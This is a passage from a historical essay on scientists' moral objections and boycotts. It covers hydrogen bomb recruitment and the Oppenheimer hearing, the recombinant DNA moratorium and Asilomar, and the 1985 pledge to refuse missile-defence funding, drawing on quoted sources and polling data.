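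The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon, and they wrote two annexes:

| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Robert Oppenheimer | Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi |
| Moral judgement | The bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" | "Necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
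| Proposal | Never produce it, whatever the Soviet Union does | Refuse to start, and invite other nations to pledge the same |
| If the Soviet Union builds one | American work would not deter it, and existing atomic bombs could answer an attack | Existing means could probably detect a test, and existing atomic bombs could answer it |

Both groups had therefore considered the argument that a rival might build the bomb first, and rejected it because they thought a large stock of fission bombs made it safe to come second. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written beforehand, according to Time, that the committee should "heartily endorse" a proposal by Lawrence to get started. Oppenheimer at first testified that he did not recall the letter.

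The report was secret advice to the government, though news of the committee's views soon spread among physicists. On 31 January 1950 President Truman overruled the committee and ordered the Commission to continue developing every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb.

### Teller's appeal and Bethe's refusal

Los Alamos needed more scientists to carry out Truman's order. In March 1950 Teller published an appeal, "Back to the Laboratories", in the *Bulletin*. He complained that physicists had been on a honeymoon with mesons, the subatomic particles then in fashion, and told them that the holiday was over because hydrogen bombs would not produce themselves. He answered the moral objection by writing that scientists were not responsible for the laws of nature, and that it was not their job to decide whether the country should build such a bomb or how it should use one.

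Few senior physicists agreed to work on the hydrogen bomb. Ford, one of John Wheeler's students at Princeton, mentions Wheeler and Teller as exceptions. Wheeler cut short a fellowship year in France to go to Los Alamos, and Ford followed him.

Bethe's refusal is the best documented, and he made it on moral grounds after a private conversation with friends. Teller visited him at Cornell in October 1949 and asked him to join the hydrogen bomb project. Bethe was tempted, and the two men went to see Oppenheimer, whom Bethe found as undecided and troubled as he was. Soon afterwards Bethe talked with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. They agreed that a war fought with hydrogen bombs, even a victorious one, would destroy the things they wanted to preserve. Bethe telephoned Teller and said that he was not coming.

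In April 1950, Bethe (1950) brought the debate over the hydrogen bomb to readers of the *Bulletin* in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*. In a talk that year titled *The Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Robert Bacher of Caltech complained that some scientists' public statements had been very frightening. He suspected that these scientists believed wars would stop if Americans became frightened enough.

Teller's personality may also have put people off. In a 1954 history of the project, Bethe recalled that Teller had wanted wartime Los Alamos to run like a physics seminar and had done little solid work on the main task. Bethe and Teller were by then on opposite sides of a bitter quarrel, so this account is not neutral, but it suggests that a different recruiter might have had more success with the same appeal.

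### Korea and a design that worked

As in 1940, a war did more to draw physicists into weapons work than a year of argument among them had. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Bethe had continued to advise Los Alamos on fission weapons, and that summer he began working on the hydrogen bomb too. He later said he had hoped to prove it impossible. In December Truman declared a national emergency, and Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, told a scientific meeting that the country must plan its manpower for the next two decades.

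The new recruits joined a struggling project. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that Teller's design would need far more tritium than expected, and that the reaction would probably die out even so. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found that they could get around the problem by using the energy of a fission bomb to compress the fuel before heating it, which makes fusion much easier.

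The new design idea changed minds faster than Teller's appeal had. Oppenheimer, whose committee had wanted nobody to build the weapon, supported the new plan. He explained in 1954 that it was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue against it. Richard Garwin, who was 23, turned the idea into a detailed design during the summer of 1951. Bethe spent about eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos, reasoning that if Americans had found the method, Soviet physicists could find it too. The argument that a rival might build the bomb had not persuaded him in 1949, but it did once the bomb looked feasible. He never came to like the bomb. Teller used to say that he was afraid of ignorance. In an interview from the 1990s that Bridger quotes, Bethe replied that he "would have been happy if we had remained ignorant".

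Teller had left Los Alamos in 1951 after a dispute over who should run the project. He and Lawrence campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which Oppenheimer's committee opposed, partly because it would compete for the same scarce people. The laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its first director, Herbert York, was 30, and he drew heavily on young scientists from Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. Livermore opened too late to contribute to the first American hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos exploded on 1 November 1952. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled.

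### An official inquiry into discouragement

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but the last dealt with the hydrogen bomb. In that charge, reprinted in the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, wrote that Oppenheimer had reportedly been "instrumental in persuading other outstanding scientists not to work on" the project. Nichols added that Oppenheimer had supposedly sent the two annexes to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it. Oppenheimer (1954), in *Oppenheimer Replies*, denied urging anyone to stay away.

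A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he had asked Oppenheimer for help with recruiting in 1950. Oppenheimer said he was neutral but suggested some good people at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which he directed. Teller wrote to all of them, and none came. Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer telling him that if the United States did not build the bomb, the Soviet Union would not either. But Bethe testified that Oppenheimer had not influenced his refusal, which weakened the charge because Bethe was the most prominent scientist whom Oppenheimer might have dissuaded.

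Oppenheimer also insisted that he had opposed only a crash programme. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* likewise says that he did not oppose hydrogen bomb research. This account is hard to reconcile with the annex he signed in 1949, which said that nobody should ever produce the weapon.

The board did not accept the charge as Nichols had worded it. It found that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer had neither opposed the project "in a positive or open manner" nor refused to cooperate. But it faulted him for not telling other scientists, who knew about his views of 1949, that he had dropped them. His attitudes therefore "undoubtedly had an adverse effect on recruitment of scientists", as quoted in Time's *A Matter of Character*. The board concluded that his enthusiastic support would have given the project "considerably more vigor". It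 also found that opposition by many people, of whom he was the most influential, "did delay the initiation of concerted effort".

The evidence does not justify the board's "undoubtedly." Teller's unanswered letters fit the board's conclusion, but they fit equally well with Ford's explanation that physicists were tired of war work. The board also compared what happened with what might have happened if Oppenheimer had campaigned for the bomb. It would have been fairer to ask what might have happened if he had never spoken against it.

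The inquiry was not neutral. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman and an old enemy of Oppenheimer's, chose the board's members, and the FBI sent Strauss reports from wiretaps on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules, but she did not rule on the merits of the case.

People who saw the same evidence at the time disagreed about it. Ward Evans, the board's third member, wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb". Smyth, dissenting when the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) reviewed the case in June, also thought the evidence did not support the hydrogen bomb allegations. Thomas Murray, who voted against Oppenheimer on other grounds, argued that a scientist has a right to voice moral doubts and that sincere moral opposition to a policy need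 not make anyone a security risk. The Commission refused by four votes to one to restore the clearance, but based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his advice about the bomb.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), 492 people at Los Alamos, more than half of the scientific staff, signed a petition in Oppenheimer's defence. His attitude had supposedly left the laboratory short-handed. The federation's Illinois chapter predicted that physicists willing to work for the government would soon face charges of having associated with Oppenheimer. The hearing itself might therefore have deterred scientists from government work. If so, the effect did not last among the leading physicists, who by Bridger's account eagerly took up new advisory posts after Sputnik.

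### The length of the delay

Senator Joseph McCarthy said on television in April 1954 that hydrogen bomb research had been held up for 18 months. The next day, President Eisenhower denied any delay. Neither man had much evidence, but the dates give a rough answer.

The committee's advice delayed the official decision by three months at most, but the reluctance of senior physicists lasted longer. It predated Truman's order in January 1950, began to weaken with the Korean War that summer, and had largely ceased to matter by mid-1951, when there was a workable design. For between six and eighteen months after the order, opposition, along with fatigue and the attractions of peacetime research, kept some experienced people away. Bethe, whose reasons are the clearest, stayed off the project for about nine months.

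The bomb itself was probably delayed by less than that. Until early 1951, extra recruits would have been working on a design that could not succeed. They might have exposed its faults sooner, and one of them might have thought of the compression idea, so their absence may have caused some delay. Teller told the board that a serious effort from 1945 could have produced the weapon about four years earlier. But his estimate starts before the committee had given any advice, and it assumes that more effort would have produced the crucial idea sooner. The Americans exploded a hydrogen device three years after the committee had guessed it would take five, and nine months before the Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test.

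Opposition seems to have affected who worked on the hydrogen bomb more than whether anyone did. Ford, Garwin and York were all 30 or younger when they started, at a time when most of the wartime generation had other plans. The older scientists' scruples can be only part of the reason the recruits were young, because young scientists are easier to recruit, with no professorships to leave and careers still to make. There were also far more young scientists than before the war because of a boom in physics, which the warnings had not stopped.

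## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the growth of genetic engineering, 1971–1982

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign piece each time it divides and can sometimes use it to make a protein, such as human insulin.

Several of the scientists who developed the recombinant DNA technique in the early 1970s also warned about it. They feared an accident, such as the escape of a gut bacterium carrying a gene that causes cancer. Unlike opponents of the hydrogen bomb, who had failed to stop work that their government wanted, the biologists persuaded their colleagues to halt some experiments for several months. Yet by 1982 the technique had spread through biology and created a new industry.

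### Berg's postponed experiment

In the late 1960s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, took a sabbatical to learn about SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. SV40 had already caused one scare by contaminating some batches of polio vaccine. Berg wanted to use the virus to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and study how genes work there. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined him in December 1970, planned to put SV40's genes into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them.

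Mertz described her plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The plan alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack, because *E. coli* lives in everybody's intestines. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), he telephoned Berg, and later compared the state of research on tumour viruses to a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Mertz remembers Berg asking who this kook was. But Berg consulted friends and colleagues, and could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk. He was willing to take the risk himself, but doubted he had the right to take it for the people around him. By the end of 1971 he had postponed the experiment.

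Mertz has given two accounts of her part. In a 1977 interview quoted in Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), she said she had believed that "we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering" and had resolved to have nothing more to do with recombinant DNA. In the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), she instead described the halt as distressing and said the decision was other people's and "above my pay grade". A letter she wrote in November 1973 doesn't fully fit either account. Colleagues had just copied frog DNA in bacteria, and she told a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), "Think of the possibilities." She was evidently still excited by the technique, whatever her scruples about using it.

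Mertz's change of topic did not slow the technique down. In the spring of 1972, while studying SV40 by other means, she worked with Ronald Davis on EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. They found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. This reduced the number of enzymes needed from six to two, and Mertz thought a bright high-school student might now manage it. That August somebody asked her whether she had put her hybrid molecules into *E. coli*, and she said she had sterilised them because of the hazard. Pollack's warning had stopped one experiment, but Mertz and Davis published the method that made such experiments easy.

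Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, used it. He studied plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main DNA and that often carry resistance to antibiotics. His interest went back to medical school, where he had seen a young doctor die of a resistant infection. In November 1972 he asked Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose laboratory made EcoRI, to collaborate. By March 1973 they had joined pieces of two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*.

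Yi argues that Berg's pause gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. That is plausible, because Berg's group already had most of what it needed and could have done the experiment first. But Cohen would probably have tried it anyway, since it followed from his own research. Berg's restraint affected who did the experiment first more than when it was done.

John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had watched Mertz's difficulties. He chose frog DNA for his own cloning experiment with Cohen and Boyer because it was much less likely to raise safety objections. By October 1973 they had shown that bacteria would copy an animal's DNA. Berg, who had not known about the experiment, was upset at losing the credit. Safety concerns had displaced work on a very small scale, from Berg's laboratory to Cohen's and Boyer's, and from tumour virus DNA to frog DNA.

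### The two letters

Boyer announced the first results in June 1973 at a conference in New Hampshire. Some of the younger scientists there worried about spreading antibiotic resistance or creating biological weapons. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on the participants' behalf and published their letter in *Science*. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The Academy then asked Berg to lead a committee.

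Meanwhile, other laboratories wanted Cohen's plasmid, the only one known to work. Berg recalled daily telephone calls from people who described "some kind of a horror experiment" without having considered the danger. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. These requests came before any public appeal to stop, so neither fear nor publicity about it can explain them. They are the best early evidence that the field would have grown without a warning.

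In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. One kind gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The signers also urged caution about cloning animal DNA. Cohen and Boyer signed, as did James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure.

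Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement from physicists in 1939, but Berg had an easier task. His co-signers included the people who had invented the technique and supplied the materials, and the field was small enough for them to know almost everybody in it. They also asked for much less, because most recombinant experiments could continue and the pause would end with a meeting about eight months later. There was also no equivalent of the fear that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first.

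### Asilomar

The conference opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 140 scientists from some 16 countries attended, along with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, announced that the meeting would not cover the genetic engineering of humans or biological weapons, which left the danger of accidents as its subject.

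The participants spent much of their time on new results. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) explains that the organisers included the science partly because they thought scientists would find a discussion of risks alone boring. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, noticed a queue for the only payphone after each session. He listened in and heard scientists describing the latest talk to colleagues at home and saying "as soon as I get back, let's get going." The meeting, called to discuss a danger, therefore spread enthusiasm and technical news, though mainly to people already in the field.

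On the third evening the lawyers told the scientists that academic freedom would not protect them if they injured somebody, and that juries would decide the lawsuits. The organisers wrote their recommendations overnight, proposing that work resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The participants approved the document the next day with a handful of votes against. Grace lists Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg among the opponents.

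### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

An NIH committee turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. He did not wait for the environmental impact statement because he thought it most urgent to let the research proceed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

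The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice, while P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers, as for the deadliest known germs. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments. At the middle level of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. At first the rules bound only scientists with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

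That summer a dispute broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over Harvard University's plan for a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, including George Wald, who had won a Nobel prize for work on vision. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. The council appointed a review board of local citizens, none of them recombinant DNA researchers. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra local precautions, and the council agreed in February.

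Congress came close to regulating the field itself. Thirty members of the House had asked for a study of the technology in 1976, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) records. In 1977 and 1978 legislators considered bills ranging from licences for laboratories to a total ban until somebody had assessed the risks. None reached the floor of either house. The NIH meanwhile loosened its own rules, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out:

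| Date | Change to the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Relaxed rules the NIH now considered unnecessarily strict, and a procedure for revising them again |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain that about 80% of studies used |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with further kinds of host cell, and simpler reporting |
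| July 1981 | Exemption of most research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | A simplified version, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

The NIH relaxed the rules because experiments had not revealed the feared dangers. Biologists had also learned in 1977 that animal genes contain stretches called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that accidentally acquired an animal gene could seldom use it.

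### The patent and the company

Both the Stanford patent and the first genetic engineering company date from the years of greatest controversy. In April 1974 Victor McElheny, a science reporter for the *New York Times*, called some scientists about another story, and they told him about the new technique and the committee considering a pause. He decided to write about the achievement first, in an article of 20 May that predicted bacteria would make insulin for diabetics. He reported the danger two months later.

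Niels Reimers, who handled inventions for Stanford, read McElheny's May article about the promise of cloning and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Cohen described the invention to the university on 24 June, about a month before his signature appeared on the letter asking for a pause. Stanford filed the application in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. Warnings played only an indirect part. McElheny learned about the technique from people who were also telling him about its risks, but a reporter on his beat would surely have heard of it before long.

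Stanford's patent application embarrassed Berg, who feared that news of it would wreck the Asilomar conference. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, refused to sign papers giving up any claim to the invention. Stanford's lawyers answered the critics by promising that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Cohen later argued that the patent would make the research safer, because the university could require companies to obey the NIH rules. By June 1976 he was telling Reimers that he would not object if Stanford abandoned the application.

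In January 1976 Robert Swanson, a 28-year-old venture capitalist, asked Boyer for ten minutes. They talked for three hours, according to Genentech's *Our Founders*, and founded the company in April. Boyer had been considering the manufacture of human hormones since 1974, and the patent office's initial approval of most of Stanford's claims in March 1975 had encouraged him. Neither founder appears to have thought the company would make a dangerous technology safer.

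The rules did influence how Genentech worked. Cloning natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at City of Hope, a hospital in southern California, to synthesize an insulin gene. The guidelines aimed mainly at unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA, so a synthetic gene avoided them. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The company produced insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the drug maker Eli Lilly signed a contract. Yi suggests that a rival might have produced it first if Asilomar had never happened.

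### Counting the entrants

A count of laboratories using recombinant DNA would overstate the number of newcomers, because the technique was a tool as well as a specialty. A biochemist who had studied the same virus for ten years could buy the enzyme EcoRI in 1977 and start making recombinant DNA without changing fields.

Citations give a rough idea of the field's growth. Small and Greenlee (1980), in *Citation Context Analysis of a Co-Citation Cluster*, grouped scientific papers by how often later authors cited them together. By the time they submitted their study in October 1979, only six years after the first cloning experiment, recombinant DNA formed a recognisable group, which they called a "large and fast moving biomedical specialty". Investors were interested too, and when Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 within 20 minutes. Even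 an opponent, Yih (1980), conceded in *Recombinant DNA* that only "a small minority" was still raising objections while the technology moved into the marketplace.

Students began moving into molecular biology about twenty years before the warnings. Fredrickson describes how, from the early 1950s, growing numbers of young scientists chose the field where genetics, biochemistry and microbiology met. Federal money was expanding the universities, and graduate students wanted a field with plenty left to discover. This growth helped cause the warnings. Many of the new molecular biologists had trained as chemists and had little practice handling germs. They sucked virus cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a plug of cotton wool for protection. Berg knew that they treated viruses as if they were chemicals, which was one of his worries.

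Money supported the growth, though probably not through a general expansion of research. Congress raised the NIH budget by about half between 1975 and 1979, but prices rose by about a third. The number of scientists applying for their first standard NIH research grant fell by nearly 18% between 1979 and 1982, while genetic engineering was booming. So the boom probably came more from biologists switching to the new technique than from extra people entering biology.

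### Who lost time, moved or left

The best-known critics had little to give up by opposing the research. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, asked in *Science* in 1976 whether scientists had the right to interfere irreversibly with evolution. He was about 70 and had retired from his chair at Columbia University. Robert Sinsheimer, who led biology at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), wanted to confine the work to a few maximum-security laboratories. In 1977 he left to run the University of California's Santa Cruz campus, where he became an early promoter of sequencing the whole human genome. Wald, the Harvard critic, had made his career in another field. These critics were not genetic engineers who quit, though their opposition may have influenced others.

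Strict rules mostly delayed researchers who wanted to clone genes from animals and their viruses. They slowed some careful researchers while a few less careful ones carried on. Berg lost the chance to make the first clone. In 1977 a UCSF team cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and eventually destroyed the clones. Young scientists racing for insulin in Boyer's laboratory thought it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules", according to an observer whom Yi quotes.

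Some of the work moved elsewhere. Tom Maniatis left Harvard for Cold Spring Harbor and then Caltech because the Cambridge dispute blocked his cloning experiments, but he returned a few years later. Walter Gilbert, also at Harvard, took part of his insulin research to a P4 laboratory in Britain but obtained only rat genes. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients, in Israel and Italy, without authorisation. The NIH penalised him through his grants for breaking its rules.

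Estimates of the total delay are fairly small. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, estimated in his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson that it was two or three years at most. Berg thought the field's early caution might have contributed much to its eventual success. He had reason to defend his decision, but he had also given up more because of it than most of the people who complained.

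It is hard to find an active recombinant DNA researcher who left for good because of the warnings. The closest case is Mertz, who went to England after her doctorate to study tumour viruses by other methods, a move Yi attributes to her ethical concerns. But she kept working on tumour viruses and later ran a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin. By then, cloning was an everyday tool in that field.

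An earlier departure looked more dramatic but was temporary. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, who had helped isolate a single bacterial gene at Harvard, held a press conference to denounce their own achievement. They said that "the bad far outweighs the good", because governments might use genetics for eugenics or weapons. Beckwith never stopped his research, but Shapiro announced that he was leaving science. When someone asked how he would live, he mentioned his inheritance, which the historian Matthew Cobb took as partly a pose. Shapiro taught genetics in Cuba for two years, but by 1973 he was at the University of Chicago, where he studied how pieces of DNA move around in bacteria.

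The 1969 affair inspired Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, to teach a class on the social dangers of genetics, which Mertz took before she went to Stanford. Signer's objections were harder to answer than Pollack's. Laboratories could test whether *E. coli* K-12 was dangerous, and the results were reassuring, but no experiment can prove that governments will not misuse genetics. The organisers of Asilomar excluded the political and ethical questions, so most biologists heard a warning that more research could answer. Someone who had stayed away from the field in 1975 for fear of an epidemic had little reason to do so by 1980.

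### Why the field grew anyway

The warnings gave the field publicity. Front pages carried news of the moratorium and the guidelines, and in 1975 the *New York Times* reported that the once "science-fictional" idea of genetic engineering had taken a long step toward reality, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts. Some students probably first heard of recombinant DNA because scientists were afraid of it, but that doesn't mean they joined the field for that reason. Cohen cited antibiotic resistance as a motive, and Boyer remembered hoping that the experiment would get him promoted. Laurence Lasky, later a Genentech scientist, discussed the influence of their 1973 paper in his oral history, *Vaccine and Adhesion Molecule Research at Genentech* (2005). The argument that a rival might get there first, so important to Szilard and later to Altman, played almost no part.

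The guidelines probably did reassure people whose permission the scientists needed. The Cambridge board approved Harvard's work on condition that it followed the NIH rules, and Congress had less reason to legislate once the NIH was acting. But reassurance cannot explain the early demand, because scientists were asking Cohen for plasmids two years before the guidelines existed. The rules also did not make the work more attractive to scientists. Boyer spent a good deal of effort avoiding them, and both the NIH and companies put more money into the field after the NIH had relaxed them. The guidelines seem to have helped mainly by preventing stricter controls.

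The science explains more than either the publicity or the rules. The technique let biologists study animal genes in detail for the first time, and it was cheap and easy. It also promised valuable drugs. Demand for it appeared within months of the first experiments and continued through a moratorium, hostile hearings and tedious regulations. A warning could delay particular experiments or send them elsewhere, but it was unlikely to keep most biologists away from such a useful tool, especially once the danger seemed small.

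Watson concluded that the warning had been a mistake, and within months of signing the 1974 letter he was calling himself a "jackass". At Asilomar he argued that nobody could quantify the risks and that his colleagues were asking for "cops in the lab". He later published an article called "Trying to Bury Asilomar". Boyer thinks that the scientists "perhaps overreacted somewhat", and Cohen has complained that they based their recommendations on "notions that were coming out of thin air".

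Defenders of the moratorium reply that it kept the public's trust. Walters wrote that people became more confident that scientists would be honest in the future because they had been willing to raise questions before anyone was harmed. He contrasted this with officials' false reassurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic. The strongest evidence for his view is that neither Congress nor Cambridge imposed a lasting ban.

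But Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations after Asilomar, with lawsuits, town meetings and bills in Congress. Much of the public alarm began with the scientists' own letter. Watson's critics can answer that reporters already knew about the technique, so the public would have learned of it anyway, perhaps from an accident or an angry whistleblower. On that view, the public listened more favorably to the scientists because they spoke first. Watson was right that the particular dangers were small, but he could not have known this in 1975 because the experiments that settled the question came later.

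The scientists who had called for caution changed their minds as the evidence came in. By 1979 Singer was complaining that the NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly. In April 1981 Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped run Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the NIH turn its guidelines into a voluntary code. But in February 1982 the NIH's advisers voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

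## The pledge to refuse missile-defence money, 1985–1988

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became known as Star Wars because many of its proposed weapons, such as lasers and small interceptor rockets, would work in space. Congress appropriated about $1.4 billion for it for fiscal year 1985 and $2.8 billion for 1986, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

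Many physicists thought that a reliable shield was impossible and that trying to build one was dangerous because it could speed up the arms race. They expected the Soviet Union to respond with decoys and more missiles, and they feared that the effort would undermine the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

### The offer to universities

In spring 1985 SDI's Innovative Science and Technology office set out to recruit academic scientists. On 29 March its officials gave university representatives a briefing paper that listed 17 narrow research areas and invited short proposals. The office soon received about three thousand inquiries and called the response "immediate and overwhelming".

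James Ionson, who ran the office, told the universities that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to the programme and encourage Congress to fund it more generously. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* quotes this remark and the reply from MIT's president, Paul Gray: "This university will not be so used." Three years later, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles asked Ionson whether he had founded the office partly to build support on campus. Ionson called the idea "absolute garbage". His 1985 remark is better evidence than this denial because he made it while recruiting.

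### The pledge and its signatures

In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile-defence programme. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois. Signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society.

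The pledge covered only one source of money, so a signer could keep a Navy grant. It asked nobody to resign, unlike later calls for staff to leave AI companies. The people who wrote it mainly wanted to deny SDI the universities' prestige, whereas Hans Bethe's refusal in 1949 had deprived the hydrogen bomb project of his skill. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every application for funds would look to Congress like a scientific endorsement.

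Kogut reported in autumn 1985 that at least 54% of the faculty in the country's top 14 physics departments had signed the pledge, according to Bridger. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. The total reached about 6,700 that year.

Support for the pledge varied between departments. At Princeton, 42 of 56 physics faculty and senior researchers signed, as did 25 of 42 mathematicians, according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985). Physics Today reported that 53 of 73 physics faculty at Illinois signed. Only a third of Harvard's physicists had signed by October 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), an editorial that urged others to do the same.

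British scientists began circulating a similar pledge in May 1986. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in at least 30 departments had signed by early November. These figures came from the organisers, who may have started with the departments most likely to agree. By then, British contractors had received £25.7 million from SDI. Of this, £8 million went to government laboratories and £6.5 million to a study of European defence, leaving at most £11.2 million for firms and universities.

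### A random sample of physicists

A petition records only the people who agree with it. Those who don't sign may support SDI, dislike petitions, fear for a grant or never have seen the form. To deal with this problem, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, hired a polling firm to telephone physicists. The firm picked 549 names at random from the American Physical Society's 1985 directory, so physicists at aerospace companies were as likely to be called as university professors. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points.

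| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the right direction? | 29% | 54% |
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |

The survey confirmed that most physicists opposed SDI, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. But more than three-quarters favoured basic laboratory research, which was roughly what Ionson's office was offering to pay for. Many signers may have agreed, since they could want the research done and still refuse to lend their names to the programme. Even in a department where most people had signed, most did not necessarily want the research to stop.

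SDI also had more support among physicists than public declarations suggested. Nearly three in ten physicists in the survey thought the programme a step in the right direction, but far fewer scientists publicly backed it than the 6,500 who signed the pledge. In 1986 supporters formed the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, with the physicist Frederick Seitz as acting chairman, and about 90 scientists joined. Around half were physicists, including John Wheeler, who had gone to Los Alamos to work on the hydrogen bomb when most of his colleagues would not.

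Another poll that spring shows how self-selection can mislead. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States and told them in his first sentence that SDI was "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. Academy members may have been more hostile to SDI than physicists in general, but nearly two-thirds of them did not answer, and supporters had little reason to reply.

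### The objection about academic freedom

Some critics of the boycott also disliked SDI. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, expressed "deep concern" about the programme's goals but warned against pressing colleagues to turn down money for political reasons. Academics depend on one another's judgement for jobs, grants and publication. He argued that if they also judge whose cause is just, a researcher may drop a good project to avoid offending people. In *Against research?*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, the writer found it odd that scientists devoted to peace would boycott work on a non-nuclear shield, but could understand a refusal to build a "killer weapon".

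Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that research money is itself the result of politics. Donald Hicks's Senate confirmation hearing for a senior Pentagon post in July 1985 is a good example. According to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*, Hicks said he was "not particularly interested" in seeing defence money go to outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. Scientists who signed the pledge therefore had reason to worry about their other military grants.

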